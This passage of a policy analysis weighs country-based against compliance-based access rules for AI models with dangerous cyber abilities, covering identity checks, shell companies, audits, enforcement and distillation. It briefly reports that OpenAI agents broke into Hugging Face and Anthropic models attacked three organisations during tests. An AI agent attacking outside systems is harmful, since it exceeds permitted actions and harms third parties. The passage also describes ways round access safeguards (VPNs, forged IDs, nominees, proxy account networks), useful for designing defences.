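The KYC duties are easier to adapt. A model provider often sells through cloud platforms and other companies' products, so it too may not know who the final user is. It could require these intermediaries to record who owns their business customers and treat a refusal as a reason to withhold the riskier abilities. Anthropic's ownership rule already depends on similar information. Neither chip rule requires a data centre to know the nationality of every employee who uses its computers, which is the kind of information Anthropic lacked on the night of the June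 order.

BIS has no comparable rules for models. When it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, it also removed the export control on model weights. Chip suppliers can now consult a published threshold, a definition of restricted customers and record-keeping instructions, but an AI developer may not find out that BIS objects to a foreign customer until it receives a letter like the one Lutnick sent on 12 June.

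## Can country or compliance be verified before access is granted?

BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of who owns a data centre's customers, but these records help only if the customers told the truth. Providers of models with dangerous capabilities have the same problem, because they usually see only photographs of an applicant's documents and answers on a form. An applicant who plans to misuse the model has a strong incentive to make both convincing.

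| Proof | What it can show | Cost to the applicant | How it fails | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Name and age, sometimes citizenship | A few minutes | Forged or borrowed documents pass; genuine ones get rejected | Someone holds a copy of the ID and often a face scan |
| Location signals, such as an internet address | Where the connection seems to come from | None | A relay service hides the real place | Can reveal a user's movements |
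| Company register | That a company exists, and its official address | Little | Registrars may not check entries | Small for the company, larger for named directors |
| Ownership records | Who owns or controls the company | Little for a simple firm, legal fees for a complex group | Stand-ins and false declarations | Exposes the owners |
| Security certificate | That an assessor approved the firm's security system | Often thousands of dollars and months of work | Narrow scope; standards slip afterwards | Small |
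| Audit | That particular controls existed when the auditor looked | Fees and staff time, repeated | The auditor sees only a sample | The auditor may see staff records |
| References and public credits | That the applicant has done real security work | Little, for an established applicant | Friends can vouch; beginners have nothing to show | May reveal clients |
| Stated purpose | What the applicant promises to do | Minutes | The applicant can lie | May reveal confidential work |

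Identity documents and ownership records matter to both tests, because a provider that doesn't restrict access by nationality still needs to know who has promised to follow its conditions.

### How well identity checks work

An online identity check usually has three steps. Software examines the document for signs of forgery, compares its photograph with a selfie, and looks for evidence that the selfie shows a live person instead of a picture or video. Impostors and honest applicants alike must pass all three. If each step wrongly rejected 4% of honest applicants, and the mistakes were independent, about 11.5% of them would fail at least one step.

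*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people across the United States, who used their own phones to photograph their faces and identity cards. The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of participants, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others, by a margin larger than chance would explain.

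All the participants were genuine, so the study doesn't show how many impostors would get through. They also used American cards, so a Kenyan security researcher might have more or less trouble than they did.

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested products that perform the first step, validating identity documents. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of seven products accepted too many fakes to meet the department's threshold, four rejected too many genuine documents, and only one met the thresholds on every measure. The product that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

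Face matching did better in the same series. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 products met all the thresholds for matching a selfie to a document. Results for detecting a live person varied widely, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. A fake document that gets past the first step may therefore still fail later, especially if it carries someone else's photograph.

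Providers can let people who fail verification try again. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells users that they get several attempts and can then ask for help. Fewer honest people should therefore lose access than the single-attempt figures suggest, but forgers also get the extra attempts.

A hostile government can issue a genuine passport in an invented name, and even a perfect document checker would accept it. This is a particular problem for a citizenship test, because the provider relies on evidence produced by the governments it is worried about.

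### What AI providers check

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves before using its upcoming models through the API. The check relied on an official identity document from one representative, according to heise online's *AI access only with verification*. The analyst Avivah Litan said in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that this kind of verification "is just not enough", because criminals can hijack the account of someone who has already passed.

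OpenAI has since partly addressed this in its cyber programme. It checks individuals' government ID, runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks and considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September 2026 individuals have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored on a physical device. A thief who has only the password can't log in. Members without a passkey can still use ChatGPT but lose the extra access.

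OpenAI also checks some basic information about organisations. A false answer on the form breaks the contract. This should worry a real company with a reputation and assets to lose, but a front company has little reason to care.

Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask some users for a passport or driver's licence, a selfie and a facial geometry template (a set of measurements of the face). According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesman told reporters that this applied to a small group of flagged accounts and would let their owners appeal. Anthropic's help page gives broader grounds for asking, including access to certain capabilities and routine checks.

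Checks like these would not have solved Anthropic's problem on the night of the June order. American states issue driver's licences to foreign residents as well as citizens, so a user can pass Anthropic's check without proving citizenship.

A passport proves one citizenship but can't prove that the holder has no other, so a dual national can show whichever passport is more convenient. It also doesn't show permanent residence in another country. The analyst in Munich would look like a foreign national from her Chinese passport, but she isn't one under the export rules because she has a green card.

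### When a passport stands in for location

In October 2026 some Claude users said Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identities with Russian passports. One said he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used Claude for work, according to The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand but not in Russia.

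The reports come from users' own posts, and nobody has confirmed why the accounts were blocked. The man in New Zealand might have been blocked for opening his account while he was still in Russia, since Anthropic lists account creation in an unsupported place among its reasons for a ban. Or Anthropic might have wrongly treated his passport as evidence of where he lived. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* says other users reportedly passed with Russian driving licences. A Russian driving licence is, if anything, better evidence that someone lives in Russia than a passport used for foreign travel, so the reports don't point to a consistent test of location.

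Location is easier to restrict than citizenship. A sponsored post published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, points out that a provider can't separate users by citizenship unless it knows who each user is, while every connection comes with an internet address. But a VPN, which relays a user's traffic through another place, changes the address the provider sees. The Insider notes that people in China use VPNs to reach Claude.

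A provider can compare a user's IP address with their phone number, their bank card and the hours when the account is active. Someone who wants to hide their location then has to make all of these match. But they can also conflict for an honest user, such as a Dane who spends the winter working in Thailand with a Danish phone and bank card.

### Company registers and hidden owners

The most defensible country test considered earlier is whether a hostile state controls an organisation. To apply it, the provider has to find out who owns the organisation, which financial institutions have decades of experience doing.

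In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), researchers posed as consultants and emailed firms that sell shell companies, which are companies with no real business. International rules require the seller to establish who really owns such a company. The researchers asked what documents they would need to provide, and counted a seller as failing if it was willing to set up the company without any identification.

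| | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for properly authenticated ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for ID without authentication | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

In the second round, about a quarter of the sellers that replied asked for no ID. A customer would have had to email about ten sellers to find an untraceable company. Governments had tightened the rules between the rounds, but the checks had not visibly improved. Findley and colleagues are cautious about the trend because they approached different groups of sellers in the two rounds. The study probably understates how weak the checks are, since it recorded which documents sellers asked for but did not test whether they would have accepted a fake.

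The results by country weaken the case for trusting a company because of where it is registered. In the first round, a customer had to approach more than 25 sellers in offshore financial centres to find one that asked for no ID, but only about ten in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Of the 660 American sellers that replied, 274 offered a company without asking for identification. An AI provider that accepted an American registration as proof of an American owner would have been relying on some of the weakest checks in the study.

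For years the British company register accepted owners' declarations without proof, and one entry named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began phasing in compulsory identity checks for directors and owners in November 2025, which should get rid of such entries. But a real person can still pass the check and then act for someone else. *Signatures for Sale*, a report on these stand-ins, known as nominees, calls them a major and underappreciated weak point. Better document checks would not expose nominees, because they can show their own genuine passports.

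Banks are somewhat better at noticing risky customers, but no better at investigating them. Three of the same researchers set up 12 shell companies in places with different reputations and approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts. A customer's apparent risk made almost no difference to whether banks were willing to open an account, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). About a third of the replies that asked for more documents didn't specify that these had to identify the real owner.

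Signs of terrorist financing did make the banks more likely to refuse or not reply. They mostly seemed to prefer turning a risky customer away to examining him more closely. If country is meant only to trigger extra scrutiny, an AI provider's staff may likewise refuse everyone in the group when scrutiny is expensive and one more customer is worth little.

AI providers have some advantages over the firms in these studies. Only a few companies offer the strongest cyber models, so an attacker can't write to thousands of them to find a careless one. A provider can also demand shareholder records and refuse applicants whose ownership it can't trace. That would stop some front companies, but it would also exclude honest family firms and investment funds with complicated structures.

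### Certificates, references and stated purpose

Evidence of compliance also has weaknesses. Some of Anthropic's applicants can use ISO 27001, a security certificate. An assessor examines how the organisation manages its security risks, but only within a scope that the organisation defines. The careless American security firm could get a certificate for the office where it stores client data while its testers in another office kept sharing logins.

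A certificate also shows only that a firm met the standard when it was assessed. Target, an American retailer, passed its assessment under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Two months later, thieves broke in and began stealing the details of about 40 million cards. One case can't show how often certified firms are breached. Simply comparing firms with and without certificates wouldn't show the effect of certification either, because careful firms are more likely to seek certificates, large firms attract more attackers, and many break-ins never become public. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a firm takes security seriously, but it doesn't give much assurance that the firm will stay secure.

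A provider can learn more by checking the particular control it cares about. If the risk is a stolen password, the provider can require a hardware key and check for it at every login, without needing a certificate or having to trust the applicant. Nothing about a user's country is as easy to observe. But the provider can directly check only controls that involve its own service. For the rest, it still needs an auditor or the firm's word.

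Public credit for finding a software flaw is harder to fake than a client reference, because the organisation that owns the software usually had to confirm the flaw. It shows that the applicant is skilled and has reported at least one flaw, but not that he reports every flaw he finds. A government's hackers could report a few minor flaws to build up a record.

An applicant's stated purpose is the weakest proof, because an attacker can copy the wording of an honest application. OpenAI may ask organisations which defensive tasks they want help with and which workspace they will use, and the provider can later compare these answers with actual use. Before granting access, it can check only whether the stated purpose is plausible, for example whether a firm that claims to test hospitals has any hospital clients.

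### What the checks do to privacy

A citizenship rule intrudes on the Americans it is meant to favour, because they have to prove their citizenship so that the provider can keep foreigners out. For a public model such as Fable 5, that would mean collecting documents from every user, most of whom would never ask for help with an exploit. A compliance rule for a restricted model also requires documents, but only from people who apply for access.

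Anthropic stores the ID images and selfies used for verification with Persona, an identity-checking company that OpenAI also uses, and can view them there when it needs to, for instance to decide an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on them and shares them with nobody else unless the law requires it. Some users still object. SC Media mentions criticism of how long Persona keeps data and of its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both companies.

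Any firm that stores such images risks leaking them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a break-in at a contractor might have exposed pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. A leak or a legal demand could endanger a dissident who uses a foreign AI model under a false name, and refusing to show ID may be the only safe choice.

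Anthropic collects much less when it needs to check whether a user is an adult. An outside company, Yoti, examines a selfie or document, deletes it, and sends back only a pass or a fail, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. Users who already have Yoti's app can share just the fact that they are over 18. A similar service could confirm that someone isn't a citizen of a listed country without giving the provider a name. But a provider that doesn't know who a user is will find it harder to recognise him if he returns after a ban.

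Checks on companies also expose personal information. In 2022, the EU's highest court ended general public access to company ownership registers because that access interfered too much with owners' privacy. The ruling also made the registers less useful to AI providers. When Anthropic asks firms to attest to background checks, employees give up personal information so that their employer can get access to the model.

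### An invented example

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access to a model and 100 of them intend to misuse it. Sixty of those 100 work for hostile states and come from listed countries, which supply 10,000 of the applicants. The other 40 are criminals from countries not on the list. These figures are invented.

A country rule refuses everyone from the listed countries, so it blocks the 60 state-backed applicants but also wrongly refuses 9,940 honest ones. If 50 of the 60 hide where they come from, the rule blocks only the other 10 and still refuses the 9,940 honest applicants, who had no reason to hide their country.

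Now suppose the provider uses a compliance check that catches 90% of misusers and refuses 2% of honest applicants. It blocks 90 of the 100 misusers and refuses 1,998 of the 99,900 honest applicants. If the 60 state-backed misusers are good at faking compliance and the check catches only 30% of them, it blocks 18 of them and 36 of the 40 criminals, for a total of 54.

The provider could also use both tests and admit only people who pass each one.

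| Rule | Can state-backed applicants hide their origin? | Share of state-backed applicants the compliance check catches | Misusers blocked | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | No | – | 60 | 9,940 |
| Country | 50 of 60 do | – | 10 | 9,940 |
| Compliance | – | 90% | 90 | 1,998 |
| Compliance | – | 30% | 54 | 1,998 |
| Both | No | 90% | 96 | about 11,739 |
| Both | No | 30% | 96 | about 11,739 |
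| Both | 50 of 60 do | 30% | 61 | about 11,739 |

Adding the country rule always turns away about 9,741 more honest applicants, but the number of additional misusers it stops depends on what applicants can fake. It stops six more if compliance is hard to fake, 42 more if compliance is easy to fake and origin is hard to hide, and seven more if state-backed applicants can both fake compliance and hide their origin. The choice between the tests therefore depends mainly on whether an attacker would find it easier to fake origin or compliance.

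The 2% error rate may be too low for the compliance check. If the check began with the best identity product in the study by Fatima and colleagues and gave people only one attempt, it would refuse about 10,490 honest applicants, more than the country rule does. But a country rule based on passports also needs an identity check. With the same product, it would refuse about 19,386 honest people: the 9,940 from listed countries and roughly 9,446 from everywhere else.

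The 90% catch rate is also optimistic because a refused attacker can apply again. If each application had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who applied seven times would have a better than even chance of getting in. An identity check helps because it lets the provider recognize repeat applications from the same person, unless he uses a different identity each time.

A lone criminal would probably find it harder to fake compliance at the higher levels than to use a VPN or buy a shell company, because he would need a business with a history, staff and some public record of security work. Country rules add little protection against him, since he may live anywhere, including in a permitted country.

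A hostile intelligence service can probably fake both its country and its compliance by running a real security firm and hiding who owns it. The experiments with shell companies suggest that hiding the owner is cheap. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on security firms used as fronts, so the 30% in the example is a guess.

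## Enforcing the conditions after access is granted

An applicant can pass every entry check and then start sharing its logins. Under a compliance rule, users therefore have to keep meeting the conditions they agreed to, and someone has to check that they do. Nationality rules need some monitoring too, since companies change owners, but people rarely change citizenship, while a firm can change its practices within a week.

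The provider of a hosted model can do much of the enforcement itself. Contract penalties and criminal law usually depend on courts, which are slower and harder to use against someone abroad.

| Means | Who acts | How fast | Does it work on a user abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and data retention | The provider or a cloud platform | At once | Yes, though local privacy law may limit storage |
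| Misuse detection | The provider | Seconds for one request, days or weeks for a pattern | Yes |
| Audit | An outside assessor or an official | Weeks, then again at intervals | Only if the user and its government let the auditor in |
| Incident report | The user | Hours, if the user notices and is honest | Not if local law requires secrecy |
| Suspension | The provider | Minutes after the decision | Yes, until the user returns under another name |
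| Contract penalty | The provider, through a court or arbitrator | Months or years | Only if the user has assets within reach |
| Criminal law | Police and prosecutors | Often years | Only with an arrest, an extradition or a local prosecution |

### What the provider can do itself

Most of the other ways of enforcing the conditions depend on the log. A useful log records which account sent each request, when and from where, and what the model answered. Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, and would have struggled to do so if it had deleted the prompts every night.

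Some honest customers still have good reason to refuse to let the provider store their logs. A log from a model that finds software flaws is partly a list of flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so anyone who stole it could use it to attack the customer. Anthropic lets some organisations use its cyber programme internally without Anthropic storing their data. If a thief got one of their logins, investigators would have little evidence of what the thief did. Customers could keep the logs themselves and promise to hand them over on request, but a dishonest customer could edit them first.

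Besides filtering single requests, the provider can look for patterns across them. It could compare the system a customer is attacking with the systems the customer has permission to test. But it might still notice an attack too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported that its models had attacked three organisations. Both companies found out only days or weeks afterwards, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). The attacks happened during the companies' own tests, which they may have watched less closely than customers' traffic. Still, a provider that misses attacks by its own agents could presumably miss a customer's too.

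Incident reports can fill some of these gaps, but the careless American security firm can't report an intruder it hasn't noticed. A firm that notices one may keep quiet if it expects to lose access and pay the provider's costs. A provider could promise not to punish firms that promptly report honest mistakes and fix the problem.

Suspension is the provider's strongest tool because it needs no court and no foreign government. It deters more when the account is harder to replace. A spammer can open another free account in minutes, whereas a testing firm that loses Anthropic's Red Team Access would have to qualify again as a different company. Strict entry checks therefore make later enforcement more effective, even if some attackers get through.

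### Penalties across borders

OpenAI's terms make customers responsible for claims that arise from misuse of their approved accounts. To collect from a customer abroad, OpenAI might need a foreign court's help, and Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad. More than 170 countries, including China and Russia, have joined the New York Convention, which commits their courts to enforce foreign awards, with some exceptions. The provider could also require a deposit before granting access, although this would be hardest on small firms.

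Criminal law has a different limit, because breaking a provider's terms usually isn't a crime in itself. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime almost everywhere, but a user who lends a colleague a login may have done nothing a prosecutor would pursue. Chip smugglers, by contrast, face prosecution because a government rule forbids the shipment. The US Commerce and Justice departments said in November that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

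### An admitted user passes access to others

A provider can make it harder for users to share a login by requiring a hardware key and watching for accounts that seem to be in two cities at once, but it can do little to stop them from sharing the model's answers. R Street Institute points out that nothing in the June order stopped an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner. Some users also have to share results as part of their work, such as a testing firm that gives its client a report.

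R Street Institute argues more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track goods by serial number, inspect warehouses and visit the buyer, but it says they can't do this with a cloud service. Hosted access still has a chokepoint, however, because every request has to pass through servers that the provider or its cloud partner controls. Serial numbers are also less reliable than R Street suggests. In one alleged smuggling scheme, people used a hair dryer to peel the stickers off genuine Nvidia servers and put them on dummies to fool compliance officers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

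According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), commercial proxy services resell Claude to customers who can't get it directly. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed different customers' requests together, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

Anthropic also says that fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, start-ups and security research programmes, and that it has tightened verification for all three. This complicates the case for basing access on compliance, because special access for researchers gives fraudsters a reason to pose as researchers.

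### An admitted user copies the model

A user can also copy a model's abilities by distillation. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, called the evidence substantial. Neither he nor OpenAI published figures that outsiders could check.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

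| Company | Exchanges alleged | What it allegedly wanted | How Anthropic says it traced the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
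| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so a usage limit on each account would have caught little of the activity. Anthropic instead looked for coordination, such as hundreds of accounts sending variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times.

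Anthropic already barred companies in China and their foreign subsidiaries from Claude, so if its account is right, its country rule failed to keep these companies out. Anthropic found them by monitoring their conduct, but only after they had collected a lot of material, and a ban could only stop them from collecting more. It detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

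These claims warrant caution. The evidence comes from a competitor that also campaigns for export controls, and it doesn't show how much any Chinese model improved. DeepSeek accounts for about 1% of the exchanges. Distillation is a normal technique, as Anthropic acknowledges, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where industry standard practice begins. Anthropic's complaint rests on terms of service and regional restrictions that it wrote itself.

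The dispute resumed in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling it from Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "open source is not open season on American IP". Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the timing made it likely that Fable 5 "had no impact as a distillation teacher". The dates support him, because the public could use Fable 5 only for three days in June and then from 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, which left less than three weeks in all to collect answers, train on them and test the result. This argument doesn't apply to the older Claude models that Moonshot allegedly used before February.

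Just Security calls the distillation claims against Chinese companies unproven and says a company making them should go to the US International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the American market. The company then would not have to enforce a judgment in China. But a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical articles and not data sent electronically, so it may not cover downloaded model weights.

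Limits on the number of requests could make distillation harder for vetted users of a cyber model. If each user were limited to 200 requests per day, a firm with 75 users, the maximum for Red Team Access, could send 15,000 per day. At that rate, it would need almost two and a half years to match MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges, but only ten days to match DeepSeek's 150,000. A lower limit would slow the copying but also hinder an honest tester whose software sends thousands of requests while scanning one client's code.

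### An intermediary hides the true customer

Nobody has published much evidence on how ownership rules work for AI models. Ownership rules for advanced chips have a longer record, because the headquarters test for buyers dates from 2023.

Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025) describes an indictment of two Chinese nationals and two Americans who allegedly used a fake real estate business in Tampa, Florida, to send hundreds of chips to China through Malaysia. The business would have passed a test based on where it was registered, and two of the four defendants would have passed one based on citizenship.

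In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) calls that company a sham, while unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) describe it as a key company behind Thailand's national AI effort. If they are right, checking who owned the company might have found nothing wrong, because the alleged lie was about where the servers would go.

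AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries a Reuters report on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The report covers 110 of the company's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth US$13.3 billion. That total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions as well as sales, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems from Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba.

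If Apex had bought restricted chips itself, the seller would have needed a licence because of Apex's Chinese parent. Apex instead rented computing power from Megaspeed, which put another company between Apex and the seller. The rules at the time did not fully cover such rentals, a gap that BIS's remote-access rule now tries to close. The *Financial Times* reported that Megaspeed had used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia partner, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. If so, Nvidia may well have known about that relationship.

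US officials also suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which would be a real deception, but nobody has publicly proved it. Reuters found nothing in the records to show hardware reaching China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors had announced no charges against the company by early December. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, some US officials suspect Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence, but officials disagree about the evidence and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. China calls the accusation groundless.

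Enforcement was slow even though officials noticed a problem early. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). That month, US agents and Singapore officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The department did not add Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Alibaba says Apex never diverted any chips and will contest the listing.

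The most useful warning sign in these cases was a mismatch between the hardware a company bought and its data-centre space. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that the number of chips Megaspeed imported did not match the size of the data centres it had disclosed. Officials also said that OBON, the Bangkok company that Engadget identifies as the buyer in the Supermicro case, lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers would need. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag. Young companies do order equipment before they have room for it, but a supplier can ask to see a lease for the planned space.

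An AI provider could make the same comparison. If a three-person firm says it tests websites for local clinics but sends two million requests a month, the provider should ask where the work comes from. The provider doesn't need to know who owns the firm to notice the mismatch, and the same check would also flag an American firm.

### Cloud resellers

A hospital might use Claude through its existing Amazon account and never deal with Anthropic. Amazon designed its Bedrock service so that model developers couldn't see customers' prompts, which many businesses wanted for confidentiality. The cloud company then knows who pays the bill and may hold the only record, if one exists, of what the customer asked.

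Splitting requests among several companies makes a suspicious pattern easier to hide. Anthropic says the proxy networks spread their traffic across its own service and other companies' clouds. If a network sends 30,000 suspicious requests a day, split evenly among the developer and two cloud companies, each company sees 10,000 and can't tell that the other 20,000 exist unless the companies share information.

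Banning a user at one company does little if the same user can keep working through another. Anthropic says it now shares technical signs of distillation with cloud companies, other AI developers and the authorities, and that partners confirmed some of its findings from activity on their own platforms. Companies can share signals such as payment details or IP addresses without handing over a hospital's prompts.

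For a model with dangerous capabilities, the developer could refuse to sell through a cloud company unless that company keeps identity and usage records for a fixed time, runs the developer's misuse checks, and cuts off customers at the developer's request. The developer could instead deal directly with approved users, which would give it one complete log but make access harder for organisations that have built their security around a cloud account. Business resellers need similar duties. The chip cases suggest that a seller shouldn't rely on intermediaries to voluntarily report problems with their best customers.

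### What an outside audit can establish

An auditor can check things that the provider's logs don't show, such as whether a firm ran background checks. But a visit proves less than it seems to. Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to confirm that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they bought, according to a report cited by Fortune (2025). An auditor who only counted the stickers on the machines could have approved a room full of dummy servers.

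*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out how outsiders could check AI developers' safety and security claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit deserves, from lower levels where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company to the highest, where the auditor can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, the best of current practice, for frontier developers in general. They want the most advanced developers to soon reach the second, where auditors have more access to private information and rely less on the company's word. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

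The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is about developers, but parts of it would work for users. An auditor could report how much of a testing firm's security they had checked directly and how much they had accepted on trust. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each one to expire when its main assumptions no longer hold. A provider could apply this by requiring a new review whenever a user changes owners, moves its security team or reports a break-in.

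A user is in some ways easier to audit than a developer, because the auditor doesn't need to understand model training. But the worst users are trying to deceive the auditor. A lower-level audit would help with the careless American firm, whose staff would probably admit to sharing logins if asked. It would do much less against an intelligence service's front company, which would have prepared its answers. Catching that company calls for something like the highest level of audit, and thousands of those would cost far more than reviewing a few developers. Providers should probably reserve demanding audits for users with access to the most dangerous model abilities.

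Auditing the developer may be more valuable. An independent auditor with access to Anthropic's records could check whether its distillation figures are sound, whether it suspends American and foreign customers for the same conduct, and whether it deletes data as promised. Outsiders now mostly have to rely on the company's own statements about all three.

### Whether enforcement abroad depends on country

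Supporters of country tests already point to the lack of extradition from Russia and China. They can add that if a provider needs a foreign government's help to enforce its conditions, it will end up asking about country anyway.

The Megaspeed affair partly supports them. Singapore is a close US partner and took part in the 2025 inspection. But its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore was investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law and working on a way for the United States to enforce its controls itself. Wong also said the US had not provided all the information Singapore requested. Singapore had already questioned Alice Huang and released her because it found no basis for prosecution, according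 to The Standard's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*.

Local law made more difference in Taiwan. In August 2026, prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China (PBS News, 2026). In 2025, Singapore had instead investigated server shipments for possible fraud after an anonymous tip, and said the case was independent of US export controls. An AI user who lies on an application form might likewise be committing fraud under local law, even if the local government has no interest in American rules about models.

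These cases show that friendship between governments doesn't guarantee enforcement. A provider needs to know whether the misuse it fears is a crime where the user works and whether the authorities there cooperate. About 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention, which requires them to outlaw hacking and help each other's investigators. Denmark has joined, but China and Russia have not. Membership is a better basis for a rule than an impression of which countries are friendly, though it doesn't guarantee that a given police force will act.

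Country therefore still matters under a compliance rule, but mainly as the place where people and their assets are located. The Danish police can arrest a Russian citizen who lives in Copenhagen, while an American who works in Moscow is nearly as hard to arrest as a Russian colleague there.

The threat of punishment matters most for abilities such as writing exploits, where suspending access may come too late to prevent harm. A provider could reasonably let a well-run firm in a country that doesn't cooperate with enforcement use the model to analyse malware but not to write exploits, unless the firm puts its staff and a substantial deposit somewhere that courts can reach them.

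## Who writes the requirements, and who is left out

If a provider requires a deposit that a court in a friendly country could seize, a Danish firm can pay it through its own bank, but a Russian firm may have no way to pay. Such a requirement can exclude applicants by country even though it doesn't mention nationality. A compliance rule treats countries alike only if applicants abroad can read the requirements, meet them from their own country, and appeal a refusal, which depends largely on who writes the rule.

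### How requirements can exclude whole countries

Some kinds of proof are available only in certain countries. Suppose an American provider requires a government security clearance for everyone who uses its model. A British firm that does defence work already has cleared staff. A Kenyan hospital may have no authority at home that clears people for its kind of work, or none whose clearance the provider would accept. Requiring an ISO 27001 certificate is fairer, because accredited assessors work in much of the world.

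High costs can also exclude countries. If a certificate and a yearly audit cost $40,000 (an invented figure), a firm with revenue of $20 million would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while a five-person firm with revenue of $200,000 would spend 20%. If a country has only small security firms, perhaps none will apply.

Approval by a single government is the hardest requirement to meet. Anthropic reviews every application for its top cyber tier with the US government. A Brazilian electricity company can buy hardware keys and hire an auditor, but it can't change how US officials view Brazil. If the officials gave reasons for a rejection, the company could at least learn whether the problem was its security or its country.

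### Rules made by developers

In her commentary for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel says that treating access as a matter of national security leads to fragmentation, exclusion and capture. Access is fragmented among developers. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and shared it early with selected partners. Seven years later, each company still sets its own access tiers, and some security researchers say they don't know what kind of access they have been given.

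Developers can at least correct a bad requirement quickly, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its programme in October. But a refused applicant can usually only ask the company that refused it to reconsider, and a firm that meets one company's requirements has to start again with the next.

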